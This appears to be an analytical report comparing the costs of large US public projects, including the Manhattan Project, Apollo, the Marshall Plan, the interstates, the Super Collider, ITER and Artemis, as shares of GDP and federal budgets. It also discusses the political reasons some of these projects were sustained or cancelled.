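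Under the Marshall Plan, the United States gave 16 European countries $13.3 billion between 1948 and 1951 to help them rebuild. The Congressional Research Service puts the 1949 appropriation at roughly 12 percent of the federal budget. Federal outlays were 14.3 percent of GDP that year, so the appropriation was about 1.7 percent of GDP, more than three times Apollo's peak. The George C. Marshall Foundation (2026) says the plan committed about 5 percent of US GDP, which is correct only as a total for three and a half years. The yearly average was about 1.3 percent.

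**Energy research.** After the 1973 Arab oil embargo, the government paid for research on nuclear, fossil and renewable energy and on energy conservation. According to the Congressional Research Service, funding peaked in 1980 at 0.1 percent of GDP and 0.5 percent of federal outlays. It totaled $40 billion from 1975 to 1980 and $118 billion from 1974 to 2008, both in 2008 dollars.

As shares of GDP at the time, those amounts add up to about 1.4 percent, with an error of perhaps 0.2 percentage points. The country therefore devoted a larger share of a year's output to energy research than to the Manhattan Project, but it did so over 35 years and had no single result that people could point to.

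**Operation Warp Speed** was a joint program that the Departments of Defense and Health and Human Services began in 2020 to develop and manufacture COVID-19 vaccines within months. The Congressional Research Service (2020) reports that it had obligated at least $10 billion by mid-October, under contracts with an estimated total value of at least $18 billion. *The Funding* (2021), from Congress's auditing office, GAO, puts obligations at $20 billion or more by mid-March 2021. That $20 billion was about 0.09 percent of GDP and 0.3 percent of a year's federal outlays. Both shares would be higher if they included later vaccine purchases.

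### What has drawn more than half a percent of GDP?

Of the ten programs, only nuclear weapons and the Marshall Plan clearly took more than 0.5 percent of GDP in any year. The Marshall Plan stayed above that level for about three years. Both programs were part of the American contest with the Soviet Union, although the Marshall Plan also had humanitarian and commercial aims.

Spending on nuclear weapons stayed above half a percent of GDP for around four decades. Schwartz put it at about $35 billion in 1998, 39 percent less than in 1990. That was roughly 0.4 percent of GDP, down from roughly 0.8 percent in 1990, so the share must have fallen below half a percent sometime in the 1990s. Even after the Cold War, the United States was spending about as large a share of its economy on nuclear weapons and their cleanup as it had on the Manhattan Project at the project's peak.

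A few other programs were close to the line. The interstates may have been above it for some years in the 1960s. Apollo was just below it on the best estimate. NASA as a whole was above it in fiscal years 1964 through 1968, again in competition with the Soviet Union.

Research with a mainly civilian purpose took far less than half a percent of GDP. The energy program peaked at about 0.1 percent, and the genome project, ITER and the LHC at 0.005 percent or lower. President Carter called the energy effort the "moral equivalent of war" in 1977, but its share of GDP never exceeded about a quarter of Apollo's peak. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the threat was largely economic and that the program had several goals, which sometimes conflicted. Its results were also meant for private companies and households, whereas the government itself was the customer for the bomb and the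 Moon landing.

A project's share of GDP depends on what its goal costs as well as on its purpose. Warp Speed responded to an emergency that was killing thousands of Americans a day at its worst, while Congress was approving trillions of dollars in relief. Congress would very likely have spent several times as much on vaccines if they had needed it. The program's 0.09 percent of GDP is therefore a poor measure of how much the government was willing to spend.

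## Why did spending on the bomb and the Moon fall soon after its peak?

Neither the Manhattan Project nor Apollo stayed near its peak share of GDP for long. One explanation is that development spending normally peaks while workers are building the plants and vehicles, then falls once the equipment works. The other is that political support ran out. The first explains most of the fall in spending on the bomb and on Apollo itself. It does not explain why NASA's total outlays fell by 44 percent between 1966 and 1973, because Congress and two presidents could have given the agency something else to build.

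Both explanations predict that spending would rise and then fall, so that pattern alone doesn't show which is right. The Congressional Research Service found the same rapid rise and decline in the energy research program of the 1970s, which had several goals rather than a single one to complete. A Planetary Society article uses both explanations for Apollo, describing its costs as a classic development curve and its spending as unsustainable. A better test is whether spending fell while political support was still strong, and what happened to proposals for more work.

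### How the bomb's money got past Congress

The earliest atomic research ran on discretionary funds that President Roosevelt could spend without asking Congress. In December 1942, when Vannevar Bush proposed moving from research to building a weapon, he wanted to keep that freedom. *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (Wellerstein, 2011) quotes Bush's warning that it would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy" to defend the request before an appropriations committee. Bush also feared that no committee would believe an atomic bomb was more than science fiction. He advised Roosevelt to ask Congress in the spring for another $315 million in discretionary funds. Roosevelt approved the program on December 28, according to Atomic Archive.

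By then the Army was running the project and paying for it with money that Congress had already voted for the Corps of Engineers. This worked until early 1944, when project leaders expected to need at least $600 million for the next fiscal year, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*. With Roosevelt's approval, they decided to tell a few people in Congress about the project.

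On February 18, 1944, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Bush and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, went to the office of House Speaker Sam Rayburn to meet him and the majority and minority leaders. Stimson went over the project's history and cost, Bush explained the science and the weapon's likely power, and Marshall described its place in Allied strategy. The three leaders promised to get the money through committee without revealing its purpose. In June, Stimson and Bush gave four senators the same briefing.

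According to the counterintelligence center's account, Bush had told the leaders what the weapon might do, but the other 500 or so members of Congress didn't know. The Congressional Research Service's description of the February meeting's result as a "blank check" seems fair, but its claim that the leaders remained completely in the dark doesn't fit that account.

The money went into the 1944 military spending bill under an item called "expediting production". In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, Catie Edmondson, a New York Times reporter who traced the money, puts the sum at $800 million. She read the floor debates in both chambers and found nobody who questioned the item. One senator had been invited to the secret briefing by telephone an hour before it began, with orders not to tell even his staff where he was going.

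The District spent $857 million in fiscal 1945, slightly more than that sum. This may be part of why Under Secretary Patterson had to go back to a House subcommittee in February 1945. The "expediting production" fund was running short, and he asked to move other War Department money into it.

### The members who wanted to know more

Some members of Congress had noticed that a very large project was under way, and in February 1945 Patterson wrote to Stimson of "a growing restlessness and impatience" over its size and cost. Constituents were passing on rumors of waste and expensive housing. The War Department had already refused to let the Truman Committee, a Senate panel that investigated war spending, visit the plutonium works at Hanford.

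The most persistent member was Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House Appropriations Committee, who liked to visit military sites to look for waste. Patterson had talked him out of one visit about a year earlier. On February 24, 1945, Patterson and Groves met Engel and two colleagues, and Patterson told them that he himself did not know what the project was. Engel replied that he had a duty to find out what the department was buying, and threatened to demand an investigation.

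Patterson proposed to satisfy Engel with a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing, roads and factories. Stimson and another Republican, John Taber, then persuaded Engel not to object on the House floor, in return for a promise that he could see some of the sites. In May, Engel, Taber and three other members of the Appropriations Committee spent two days at Oak Ridge. They came back convinced that the Army had spent the money well, and they were ready to support the next year's budget.

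That visit was the closest the project came to a political test during the war, and it was an easy one. The Speaker had helped choose the five members, Groves showed them around, and the District had already spent about $1.6 billion. Engel had complained about waste and secrecy, and he could hardly have objected to the bomb itself because he hadn't heard of it.

The public had even less opportunity to object. Congress and the president could count on public support for the war, as the Congressional Research Service points out, and the bomb was part of the war effort. But nobody asked voters or most of their representatives whether the bomb itself was worth 0.4 percent of GDP. Wellerstein (2013), in *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project*, adds that secrecy also hid the overruns. The cost grew to about five times Bush's estimate of $400 million without public debate. Officials would have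 had to defend each increase if the budget had been open.

### The bomb's spending fell before the war ended

The Manhattan District's monthly accounts show when spending on the bomb began to fall. The table groups them by half-year and compares them with total federal spending, from FRED's *Federal Budget Expenditures, Total for United States*.

| Half-year | Manhattan Project, $ million | All federal spending, $ billion |
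|---|---|---|
| July–December 1943 | 284 | 45.0 |
| January–June 1944 | 446 | 48.7 |
| July–December 1944 | 493 | 48.4 |
| January–June 1945 | 364 | 52.0 |
| July–December 1945 | 246 | 38.6 |

In the first half of 1945, the Manhattan Project's spending fell by 26 percent while federal spending rose by 7 percent. The fall fits well with the end of construction. Nearly three quarters of the project's money went on plant, and the workforce had peaked in June 1944. By early 1945 the big factories were mostly built, and the District was paying to run them. Loss of political support can't explain the fall, because the war was at its most expensive and congressional leaders had promised to provide whatever the project needed.

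The Japanese surrender made little immediate difference to spending. In July and August 1945 the District spent about $43 million a month, roughly half its average in the second half of 1944. For the rest of 1945 it spent about $40 million a month. Spending next dropped sharply in early 1946, to $18 million a month.

About three fifths of the decline from the peak half-year to that low point therefore came before the war ended, and the cost curve accounts for that part.

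The other two fifths came after the bomb had served its purpose and there was no longer a reason to hurry. The whole government was also cutting back. Monthly federal spending fell from $9.6 billion in June 1945 to $4.9 billion in January 1946.

The government also had no settled policy for atomic energy in peacetime. Wellerstein blames wartime haste and secrecy for this, and for the decline of the bomb plants until the late 1940s. The members of the new Atomic Energy Commission began by surveying what they were about to take over. They set out for Oak Ridge on November 12, 1946, and spent two weeks briefly inspecting the main sites. By then spending had recovered a little, to $171 million for the second half of 1946.

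The postwar decline is better explained by demobilization and indecision than by a loss of support for nuclear weapons. By 1952, after the first Soviet atomic test and the outbreak of the Korean War, the Commission was spending at close to the Manhattan District's peak monthly rate.

### What Americans thought of paying for Apollo

Polls taken throughout the 1960s give direct evidence of public opinion on Apollo. *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight* (Launius, 2003) collects many of the results. A majority said that Apollo was worth its cost in only one poll, at the time of the first landing in July 1969, and that majority was just 53 percent. The table adds results from Gallup and The New Atlantis, a journal of science and society, along with Gallup's well-known poll of May 1961.

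| Date | Question, in brief | Yes, % | No, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1961 | Spend about $40 billion, or $225 a person, to send a man to the Moon? | 33 | 58 |
| 1964 | "Go all out to beat the Russians" to the Moon? ("No" is "not too important") | 26 | 66 |
| 1965 | Do everything possible, regardless of cost, to be first on the Moon? | 39 | – |
| 1967 | Is it important to try to send a man to the Moon before Russia? | 33 | – |
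| July 1969 | Was Apollo worth its cost? | 53 | – |
| July 1969 | Set aside money to try to land an astronaut on Mars? | 39 | 53 |
| April 1970 | Was landing on the Moon worth $4 billion a year for nine years? | 39 | 56 |

Poll results depend heavily on the wording of the question. The New Atlantis notes that the space program appeared about twice as popular in May 1961 when Gallup did not mention the cost. The effect also appeared in a 2003 survey reported by KTVZ, an Oregon broadcaster, in which support for a new Moon program was 22 points lower when the question included the words "spending billions of dollars". Questions that mention the cost are more useful here because the issue is whether people would pay.

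Launius found majority support for government funding of human trips to the Moon only once in the 1960s, in October 1965. Even that year, when the pollster Louis Harris asked people to choose between the space program and another use of the money, such as schools, slum clearance, a tax cut or desalination, 51 to 58 percent chose the alternative each time. Only 4 percent named reaching the Moon before Russia as one of the government's top three priorities.

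Launius also writes that about 80 percent of the public has favored the status quo in space funding since 1965. This is hard to reconcile with other figures in the same article. In the summer of 1965, a third of Americans wanted to cut the space budget and 16 percent wanted to increase it, so at most about half could have wanted to keep it the same.

Over the next three and a half years, the share who wanted cuts rose from a third to 40 percent, and the share who wanted an increase fell to 14 percent. This shift was small, while NASA's outlays fell by 28 percent between fiscal 1966 and 1969. Most people had opposed the expense in 1961, just before Apollo's funding grew tenfold. There had never been much public enthusiasm to lose, but politicians became less willing to spend the money without it.

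### Presidents, Congress and the price of the race

President Kennedy had doubts about the cost of the Moon landing within eighteen months of announcing it as a goal. In a taped meeting on November 21, 1962, he told James Webb, NASA's administrator, that it had to be the agency's top priority because he was "not that interested in space". He complained that the "fantastic" expenditures had wrecked the budget and other domestic programs, and said that only beating the Soviet Union could justify them.

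NASA took just 2.3 percent of federal outlays that fiscal year, so "wrecked" was an exaggeration. But the remark shows how conditional the support was. If the race was the only justification for the spending, winning it would remove the reason to continue, so Apollo's success was itself part of why it lost political support.

Congress was also uneasy early on. In 1963 it cut NASA's request for fiscal 1964 by almost 11 percent, from $5.7 billion to $5.1 billion, although the agency's funding still rose sharply. That September, Kennedy suggested at the United Nations that the United States and the Soviet Union go to the Moon together.

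The lasting decline began with the budget for fiscal 1967. The table compares what President Johnson requested for NASA with what Congress appropriated.

| Fiscal year | Request, $ billion | Appropriation, $ billion | Cut by Congress, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 5.26 | 5.18 | 1.6 |
| 1967 | 5.01 | 4.97 | 0.9 |
| 1968 | 5.10 | 4.59 | 10.0 |
| 1969 | 4.37 | 4.00 | 8.6 |

Most of the 1967 reduction came from President Johnson, who asked for less than Congress had provided the year before. Congress cut very little more. In 1968 Johnson requested an increase, but Congress removed half a billion dollars. Over the three years, congressional cuts totaled $0.93 billion, or 79 percent of the fall in appropriations. This probably overstates Congress's part, because presidents tend not to request money they expect to lose.

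The Vietnam War was the main competitor for the money. Johnson was also trying to protect the Great Society, his programs on poverty, health and education. Launius quotes Newsweek, which blamed the space program's decline on the war and the condition of the poor and the cities, and said spaceflight had come to seem like "an embarrassing national self-indulgence".

A fire during a launchpad test killed three Apollo astronauts in January 1967, which weakened NASA's case that year. Johnson accepted the deep cut for fiscal 1968 while he was trying to get a tax increase through Congress. When Congress passed the tax in June 1968, it also required $6 billion in spending cuts across the government.

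### What Washington refused to build next

The cuts fell mainly on what was supposed to follow Apollo. NASA wanted to reuse the Saturn rockets and Apollo spacecraft for long stays in orbit and longer expeditions on the Moon, under a plan called the Apollo Applications Program. It asked for about $455 million for this in fiscal 1968 and received well under $350 million. The plan eventually shrank to a single space station, Skylab. In 1967 Congress also refused to pay for Voyager, a proposed robotic landing on Mars. (NASA later reused the name for its probes to the outer planets.)

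In August 1968, almost a year before anyone walked on the Moon, NASA administrator James Webb stopped production of the Saturn V after the fifteenth rocket. A government planning to continue at anything like Apollo's pace would have needed more.

The first Moon landing did not reverse the decline in spending. In September 1969, a group under Vice President Spiro Agnew proposed space stations, a base on the Moon and a human landing on Mars, possibly in the 1980s. President Nixon declined to commit to the plan, and in March 1970 he said that space spending would have to compete with other national priorities. Gallup's poll on Mars, taken within days of the Moon landing, suggests that few voters would have objected to his decision.

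NASA also canceled three of the planned Moon landings in 1970. The last two cancellations saved only about $40 million, because the agency had already paid for most of the hardware. Most of the program's spending was already over by then, so politicians could save little by ending it early.

The rejected plans are the best evidence that completion was not the only reason spending fell, but they mostly concern NASA's overall budget, not Apollo's. Apollo's own spending had fallen 27 percent from its peak by the end of June 1969, while the government was still committed to the landing. The official reason for ending the funding, in NASA's budget for fiscal 1974, was that "the planned objectives of the Apollo program have been accomplished".

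By a rough calculation, the canceled landings account for little of the decline in Apollo's spending. Apollo cost about $2.1 billion in fiscal 1971 through 1973, when NASA flew its last four missions to the Moon, or about $0.5 billion per mission. At that price, the three canceled missions would have cost $1.5 billion. If annual spending had stayed at its 1967 level through 1973, Apollo would have cost $10.8 billion more than it did. The canceled missions explain at most a seventh of that gap, and the cost curve explains nearly all the rest.

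For NASA as a whole, politics explains much more of the decline. Apollo's annual funding was about $3.2 billion lower in 1973 than in 1966. Between a sixth and a third of that money went to NASA's other work, depending on whether the 1966 figure is outlays or obligations, and the rest left the agency. Completing Apollo freed the money, but the decision not to spend it on another space program was political.

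If NASA's outlays had stayed at their 1966 level, with no adjustment for inflation, the agency would have spent about $13 billion more by the middle of 1973, half of what Apollo cost. Instead, its outlays levelled off at $3.3 billion to $3.4 billion a year from 1971. In January 1972 Nixon approved the space shuttle, a smaller project that NASA expected to fit within a budget of about that size.

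## What kept other projects funded for decades, and what ended some of them?

Congress voted NASA's money one year at a time, so it could shrink the space program by appropriating less. The interstate highways and CERN had more protection, because a law reserved a fuel tax for the interstates and a treaty requires CERN's member states to pay it every year. But the fuel tax stopped covering federal road spending almost twenty years ago, and Congress has kept the roads funded anyway. In 1993 Congress canceled the Superconducting Super Collider, which cost less than 0.01 percent of GDP a year. For American projects, the number of places that gain from the spending explains survival better than the size of the budget or the source of the money.

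### A tax reserved for roads

President Eisenhower wanted to borrow the money for the interstates. Under General Clay's plan, a new federal corporation would sell $25 billion in bonds and repay them over about thirty years from the existing fuel tax of 2 cents a gallon. Harry Byrd, the Virginia Democrat who chaired the Senate Finance Committee, objected to paying $11.5 billion in interest and to keeping the debt outside the legal debt limit, as Weingroff recounts in *Kill The Bill*.

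The Senate rejected the plan in May 1955 by 60 votes to 31. The House rejected it in July, then voted 292 to 123 against an alternative that would have raised taxes on highway users. Trucking, oil and tire companies had lobbied hard against the taxes. Speaker Sam Rayburn blamed "the people who were going to have to pay for these roads".

Within a year almost all the opposition had gone, and in June 1956 the Senate approved the final interstate highway bill by 89 votes to 1. The Federal Highway Administration points to two changes. Truckers had decided they could accept a tax increase of a cent or two if the burden was fairly shared. The Bureau of Public Roads had also chosen the remaining city routes and given every member of Congress a book of maps showing where the interstates would run in 100 urban areas.

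The 1956 law raised the fuel tax to 3 cents a gallon and put the proceeds, along with other taxes on road users, into a new Highway Trust Fund. The law authorized $25 billion for the interstates over thirteen fiscal years, which let the states plan well ahead. The federal government paid as much as 90 percent of the cost because the governors had insisted that the states contribute no more than they already did under a 1954 law.

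This made it expensive for a state to back out. A state that dropped a $10 million section would save $1 million of its own money but lose $9 million of federal money. From the fourth year, the government divided the funds in proportion to what each state still needed to finish its routes, so states with costly mountain or city sections got more. Canceling the program would also have freed no money for schools or defense unless Congress rewrote the tax law.

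Nearly every member of the House had a local reason to support the interstate highways. The routes crossed or touched 406 congressional districts, 93 percent of the total, according to the National Highway Users Conference's *93 per cent of all congressional districts have interstate routes*. The group lobbied for more road building and wanted to refute a rumor that the routes bypassed many districts. Its count includes districts where a road only crossed a corner, so the share that gained much was probably lower. Even so, few federal construction programs have reached nearly as many districts.

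### The fund ran short, and the roads went on

Byrd had added a safeguard to the 1956 law that required the government to cut every state's allotment in proportion if the trust fund was going to run short. The fund was in trouble within three years, and Eisenhower asked for a temporary tax increase of 1.5 cents a gallon. When Congress had still not acted by June 1959, Eisenhower (1959) warned that the states would get no new interstate money that summer.

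The Senate rejected the tax increase by 46 to 33. The administration then withheld all $2.5 billion it was due to allot to the states in July, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *60 Years Ago Today*. The Senate Finance Committee's *Highway Revenue Act of 1959* (1959) shows that by September the Senate was considering a smaller increase, to 4 cents until July 1961. Congress passed an increase to 4 cents, and the tax never went back to 3 cents.

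The trust fund worked well for its first fifty years, but since 2007 it has needed $272 billion from general revenue, according to Davis and Higgins (2026), in *The Last Exit*. They give three reasons:

- Driving grew by 4.5 percent a year in the 1950s and 1960s, but by only 0.8 percent a year after the early 2000s.
- Cars now burn about four gallons of fuel per 100 miles, down from seven in the mid-1960s, so each mile brings in less tax.
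- Congress has approved more spending than the fund can support, without raising the tax rates since 1993. New spending authority was 97 percent of the fund's income in fiscal 1997 and 169 percent in fiscal 2026.

The table combines the fund's highway and transit accounts, using the Congressional Budget Office's *Highway Trust Fund Accounts* (2026).

| Fiscal year | Tax receipts, $ billion | Spending, $ billion | Taxes as % of spending |
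|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 (actual) | 44.2 | 74.8 | 59 |
| 2026 (projected) | 47.2 | 79.2 | 60 |
| 2031 (projected) | 50.0 | 85.0 | 59 |
| 2036 (projected) | 52.5 | 92.1 | 57 |

A 2021 law transferred $118 billion from the general fund to the Highway Trust Fund. When the law expired in September 2026, Congress had been relying on such transfers for 18 years (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Lawmakers then extended the road programs only to December 11, 2026 (Obando, 2026, *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11*). The House's proposed replacement for the 2021 law would need almost $150 billion more by 2031 (Eno Center for Transportation, 2026, *CBO Says House Surface Bill Needs $150B GF Transfer Through 2031*).

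The reserved tax helped get the interstates built, but it can't explain why federal road spending has lasted. Byrd's rule was supposed to shrink the program when the fund ran short, but Congress has added general revenue instead. The fund still spends about a quarter of a percent of GDP a year, now mostly on roads and transit other than new interstates.

### Treaty payments at CERN, yearly votes for ITER

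Twelve European governments signed CERN's founding convention in 1953. The convention ties each member's payment to national income, so members don't have to negotiate new shares for every project. Their delegates set the laboratory's budget in a council where each country has one vote. A national parliament that dislikes a particular accelerator can't remove it from that budget. Its government can argue in the council for lower spending, or leave CERN and lose access to everything else the laboratory offers. Spain left in 1969 and rejoined in 1983.

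The convention protects CERN's existence better than its budget. In 1996 Germany, under financial strain after reunification, pressed for savings, and the council lowered all members' contributions. Five years later CERN discovered a large cost overrun on the LHC. It borrowed money, cut other work and finished the machine later than planned. The overrun hurt CERN's smaller experiments, but it never led to a vote in one country that could end the project.

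ITER is also based on an international agreement, but each government has to fund its components from its own budget. In the United States, Congress has to appropriate the money every year.

Congress has stopped funding ITER once before. American scientists had worked on the design since the 1980s with Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union (later Russia). By 1998 the reactor was expected to cost around $10 billion, and Congress refused to continue funding it. The United States left the project in 1999. The remaining partners redesigned the reactor to cost about half as much, and President George W. Bush announced in January 2003 that the United States would rejoin the negotiations.

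The United States signed the ITER agreement in November 2006. Thirteen months later, Congress provided $10.7 million for fiscal 2008 instead of the $160 million the administration had requested, a cut of 93 percent. The agreement didn't allow members to withdraw in its first ten years, and a member that withdrew later would still owe its share of the construction cost. But the other governments couldn't make Congress appropriate the money, so they could only wait for late American parts. Congress restored most of the funding the next year, with $124 million.

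At CERN, the members must decide together to cut off a single project, while at ITER one legislature can stop its own contribution in an ordinary budget bill.

### The genome project's small place in a large budget

Congress funded the Human Genome Project year by year, as it did Apollo, without a treaty or reserved tax, but the project took only a small share of the budgets of the agencies that ran it. In 1991 NIH spent $87 million on it, about 1 percent of the NIH budget, according to the Congressional Budget Office study *Large Nondefense R&D Projects in the Budget* (Moore and Webre 1991). Cancer research and AIDS research each received more than five times as much from NIH.

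The NIH budget also grew throughout the genome project, roughly doubling between fiscal 1998 and 2003, so the project could expand without the agency cutting its other research. In 2003 the project was still only about 1.4 percent of the NIH budget.

Congress could cut the Human Genome Project's budget without ruining the project. Moore and Webre expected it to receive $260 million in 1995, and it got $223 million. With less money, laboratories could map less that year, and researchers could still use a partial map, whereas an accelerator can't collide particles until its ring is finished. The project also had supporters at many universities, because about half of its money through 1995 was due to go to individual laboratories and single investigators, much as NIH usually funds research.

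### The Super Collider

The Superconducting Super Collider was to be a 54-mile ring near Waxahachie, Texas, where physicists would collide protons at much higher energies than the LHC later reached. Congress canceled it in October 1993, after it had cost about $2 billion. It was then about a fifth complete, according to Time's *The $2 Billion Hole*.

The Superconducting Super Collider was a very small burden on the economy. The spending bill for fiscal 1994 originally included $640 million for it, about 0.009 percent of GDP and 0.04 percent of federal outlays. Apollo's share of GDP at its peak was about 50 times as large.

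The projected cost of the Superconducting Super Collider kept rising. In 1989 a senior Energy Department official promised that the government would build it for $5.9 billion or not at all, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Looking Back* (1993). By 1991 the official estimate was $8.2 billion, and the department's own independent estimators thought the cost would be almost 45 percent higher than that. In 1993 the energy secretary told Congress to expect something under $11 billion, with no firm figure until the following June.

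The department had also counted on $2.6 billion from outside the federal government. Texas promised $1 billion, but other countries offered little. They could join as paying partners, but the United States had already chosen the site and design, so they had less reason to contribute than CERN's members did.

On June 24, 1993, the House voted 280 to 150 to end construction of the Superconducting Super Collider, according to the American Institute of Physics' *House Roll Call Vote on Cancellation of Superconducting Super Collider* (1993). The institute thought the Senate might save the project, as it had the year before. Senior members of the appropriations committees restored full funding when the two chambers negotiated a joint bill, but they kept the collider's main House opponents out of the talks. This angered many representatives, and on October 19 the House sent the bill back with instructions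 to terminate the project.

The House vote to terminate the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC) was 282 to 143, according to the American Institute of Physics' *House Vote on Termination of the SSC* (1993) (the American Physical Society's *October 1993* gives a later date and one more vote against). Two days later the negotiators gave in, according to the institute's *It's Over* (1993). President Clinton called the decision "a serious loss" for science but signed the bill, and the $640 million went toward shutting the project down, according to Deseret News' *Clinton reluctantly kills super collider project* (1993).

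The collider would have lost by roughly 200 votes to 110 even without the large class of new representatives, whom many people blamed at the time. They had been elected on promises to cut spending and voted 81 to 32 against it. Party politics also explains little of the result, since about a third of the Democrats and a third of the Republicans voted to keep the collider.

Rising costs and poor accounting certainly hurt the project. It had no system that could accurately track its spending, which made it easy to criticize. But the interstates and ITER both survived large overruns, so overruns seem to end a project mainly when it has few supporters.

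Support for the collider had narrowed. In the 1980s, 25 states competed to host it, partly for the jobs. Local politicians and members of Congress saw a promise of 15,000 jobs, the Los Angeles Times (1993) reports. After the Energy Department picked Texas in 1988, politicians in the losing states no longer had that reason to defend the collider's budget.

NASA's space station is the most useful comparison because the House voted to keep it, 216 to 215, the day before voting to kill the collider. The station was also over budget, and it cost more than $2 billion a year, at least three times as much as the collider. The American Institute of Physics attributes the different outcomes partly to the station's jobs, which were more numerous and spread across many more parts of the country. A collider spokesman complained that the project was "big enough to be visible" but didn't provide enough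 jobs to outweigh the appeal of canceling it.

### Were big projects crowding out small ones?

Many scientists outside particle physics wanted the collider stopped because they expected it to take money from their own work. Moore and Webre had investigated that fear two years earlier. They listed 80 large civilian research projects and facilities, most costing more than $25 million, and compared spending on them with the totals for civilian research, each agency and all domestic programs.

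Moore and Webre's best evidence of crowding out came from the space shuttle. In the early 1980s, the three largest projects took just over a quarter of all federal civilian research money, and the shuttle accounted for nearly all of that share. NASA's spending on shuttle development grew faster than inflation, while its spending on other research did not. They found no sign that the shuttle had taken money from other agencies, such as the National Science Foundation.

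The conclusion was tentative, because nobody could know whether Congress would have given the shuttle's money to smaller projects, and a big project might attract funds that an agency wouldn't otherwise get. The results also depended on whether the shuttle counted as research. Without it, the share going to large projects rose steadily through the 1980s, with no early peak.

In the 1990s, whether large projects would crowd out other science depended on the size of the total science and space budget. The first Bush administration planned to increase spending on the space station, an Earth observation system, the Superconducting Super Collider and other science. If Congress funded those three projects in full but froze the science and space budget at its 1991 level, everything else in that budget would get 45 percent less in 1996 than the administration had planned. A 1990 law had capped discretionary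 spending, which made such a choice realistic.

The collider's cost was tiny as a share of GDP but large relative to the Energy Department's civilian budget. The $534 million requested for it in 1992 equaled about 12 percent of that budget for the year before. Under the administration's plan, the department's three largest projects, led by the collider, would grow from 10 percent of its civilian budget in 1990 to 28 percent in 1996, while its other civilian programs would shrink by 30 percent after inflation. Officials and researchers in those programs had good reason to see the collider as a threat. The genome project, by contrast, took only 1 percent of the NIH budget.

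Canceling the collider did not, however, increase funding for other areas of physics. According to the American Physical Society, the main beneficiary was the LHC, because American particle physicists won support for a larger part in it. CERN's *Superconducting Super Collider project cancelled* notes that the LHC had become the only candidate for a new collider of its kind. A big project can therefore reduce funding for smaller ones in the same budget, and canceling it may not restore that funding.

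Moore and Webre also considered whether Congress should fund large projects several years at a time. In defense, this had saved money on weapons that were already designed, but it worked less well for new ones, whose costs were uncertain. Congress would also lose its yearly chance to reconsider a project. The interstates suited long-term funding because engineers already knew how to build roads. The collider's costs were less certain, like those of a new weapon, and several years of guaranteed money might only have delayed the argument over them.

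### Artemis, a Moon program on a modest budget

NASA's Artemis program has lasted since 2017 on yearly appropriations. NASA has spent an average of about $6 billion a year on it, according to Dreier, compared with about $42 billion in Apollo's most expensive year, both adjusted for inflation. Six billion dollars was about 0.02 percent of GDP and 0.09 percent of federal outlays in 2025.

That average probably leaves out some costs. At $6 billion a year, Artemis would have spent about $54 billion by the end of fiscal 2026. It would then have to spend about $25 billion a year, roughly NASA's whole budget, to reach the $105 billion that Dreier expects by the first landing, planned for 2028. The Planetary Society's *Artemis vs. Apollo* forecasts part of that $105 billion from the president's budget request for 2026 and extra money from a 2025 law. Spread over eleven years, the total comes to about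 $9.5 billion a year, or 0.03 percent of GDP. By either measure, Artemis takes less than a tenth of Apollo's peak share.

Artemis's low, steady budget has made the program easier to keep but slower. For most of its history, Artemis received about the same amount each year, regardless of the engineering problems it faced. NASA also lost about one in five of its employees in 2025 and now has around 14,000 civil servants, the fewest since before Kennedy announced the Moon goal in 1961.

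When President Obama moved to cancel Constellation, an earlier Moon program, in 2010, Congress kept its Orion capsule and ordered NASA to build a new heavy rocket, largely with existing contractors. Artemis now uses both the capsule and the rocket. Congress was protecting existing jobs and contractors as much as a plan to reach the Moon.

### Size, source of money or breadth?

The table compares the projects on the three possible explanations. The figures for ITER cover only the American contribution.

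| Project | Peak share of GDP, % | Protection from yearly votes | Where the benefits went | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interstates | about 0.5 | Reserved tax and long authorizations | Nearly every House district | Built, and road funding continues |
| Space station | about 0.03 (early 1990s) | None | Many states | Survived in 1993 by one vote |
| Artemis | 0.02–0.03 (average) | Little | Many states | Continuing |
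| Super Collider | about 0.009 | None | Mainly Texas | Canceled |
| LHC | about 0.005 | Treaty | Industry and universities in all member states | Built |
| Human Genome Project | 0.004 | None | Laboratories at many universities | Finished |
| ITER | about 0.001 | International agreement, but a yearly vote | Some American companies and laboratories | Nearly stopped in 2008, then restored |

A project's share of GDP doesn't predict its survival. The interstates took more than fifty times the Superconducting Super Collider's share and the space station about three times, yet both survived and the collider was canceled. A project's share of its own agency's budget is more useful, because a larger share means more colleagues could lose funding to it. This helps explain why the genome project had less trouble keeping its funding than the collider did, although the shuttle survived despite taking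 a large part of NASA's budget.

A protected source of money helps. It kept interstate construction going between the major highway laws, and it best explains CERN's lasting support, since member states can't easily stop funding an individual project. In the United States, though, Congress can always change the arrangement. It has covered shortfalls in a road fund that was supposed to spend only its own income, and it cut U.S. funding for ITER despite an international agreement.

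Breadth fits the American cases best, especially the 1993 votes that kept the station and ended the collider. But breadth isn't enough on its own, since the House rejected the interstates in 1955 when the people who would pay for them objected, and the station survived by only one vote. The collider was also very poorly managed, which makes it an imperfect comparison with the station.

Apollo is the hardest case for the explanation that widely spread jobs keep a program funded. Its contractors employed hundreds of thousands of people across the country, but NASA's spending still fell by 44 percent in seven years. Those contractors and their representatives may have helped NASA win approval for the shuttle in 1972, but they couldn't keep its budget at the 1966 level. Spreading jobs widely seems to protect a program from cancellation much better than it protects a peak budget.

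## What would the same shares come to in today's economy and federal budget?

A program that took the Manhattan Project's peak share of US GDP would cost about $126 billion a year today, and one that took Apollo's would cost about $155 billion. At their peak shares of the federal budget, the figures would be $68 billion for the Manhattan Project and $200 billion for Apollo. The two programs are therefore similar in size when measured against GDP, but Apollo is about three times as large when measured against the budget.

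These amounts are for fiscal 2026, which ended on September 30. The government spent $7.40 trillion that year and ran a deficit of $1.99 trillion, which the Treasury put at 6.2 percent of GDP (Burns 2026, *US annual budget gap hits nearly $2 trillion, largest in 5 years*). That ratio implies a GDP of about $32.1 trillion. The calculations below use about $32.3 trillion, from quarterly data for the same twelve months. Spending was 23 percent of GDP by either estimate.

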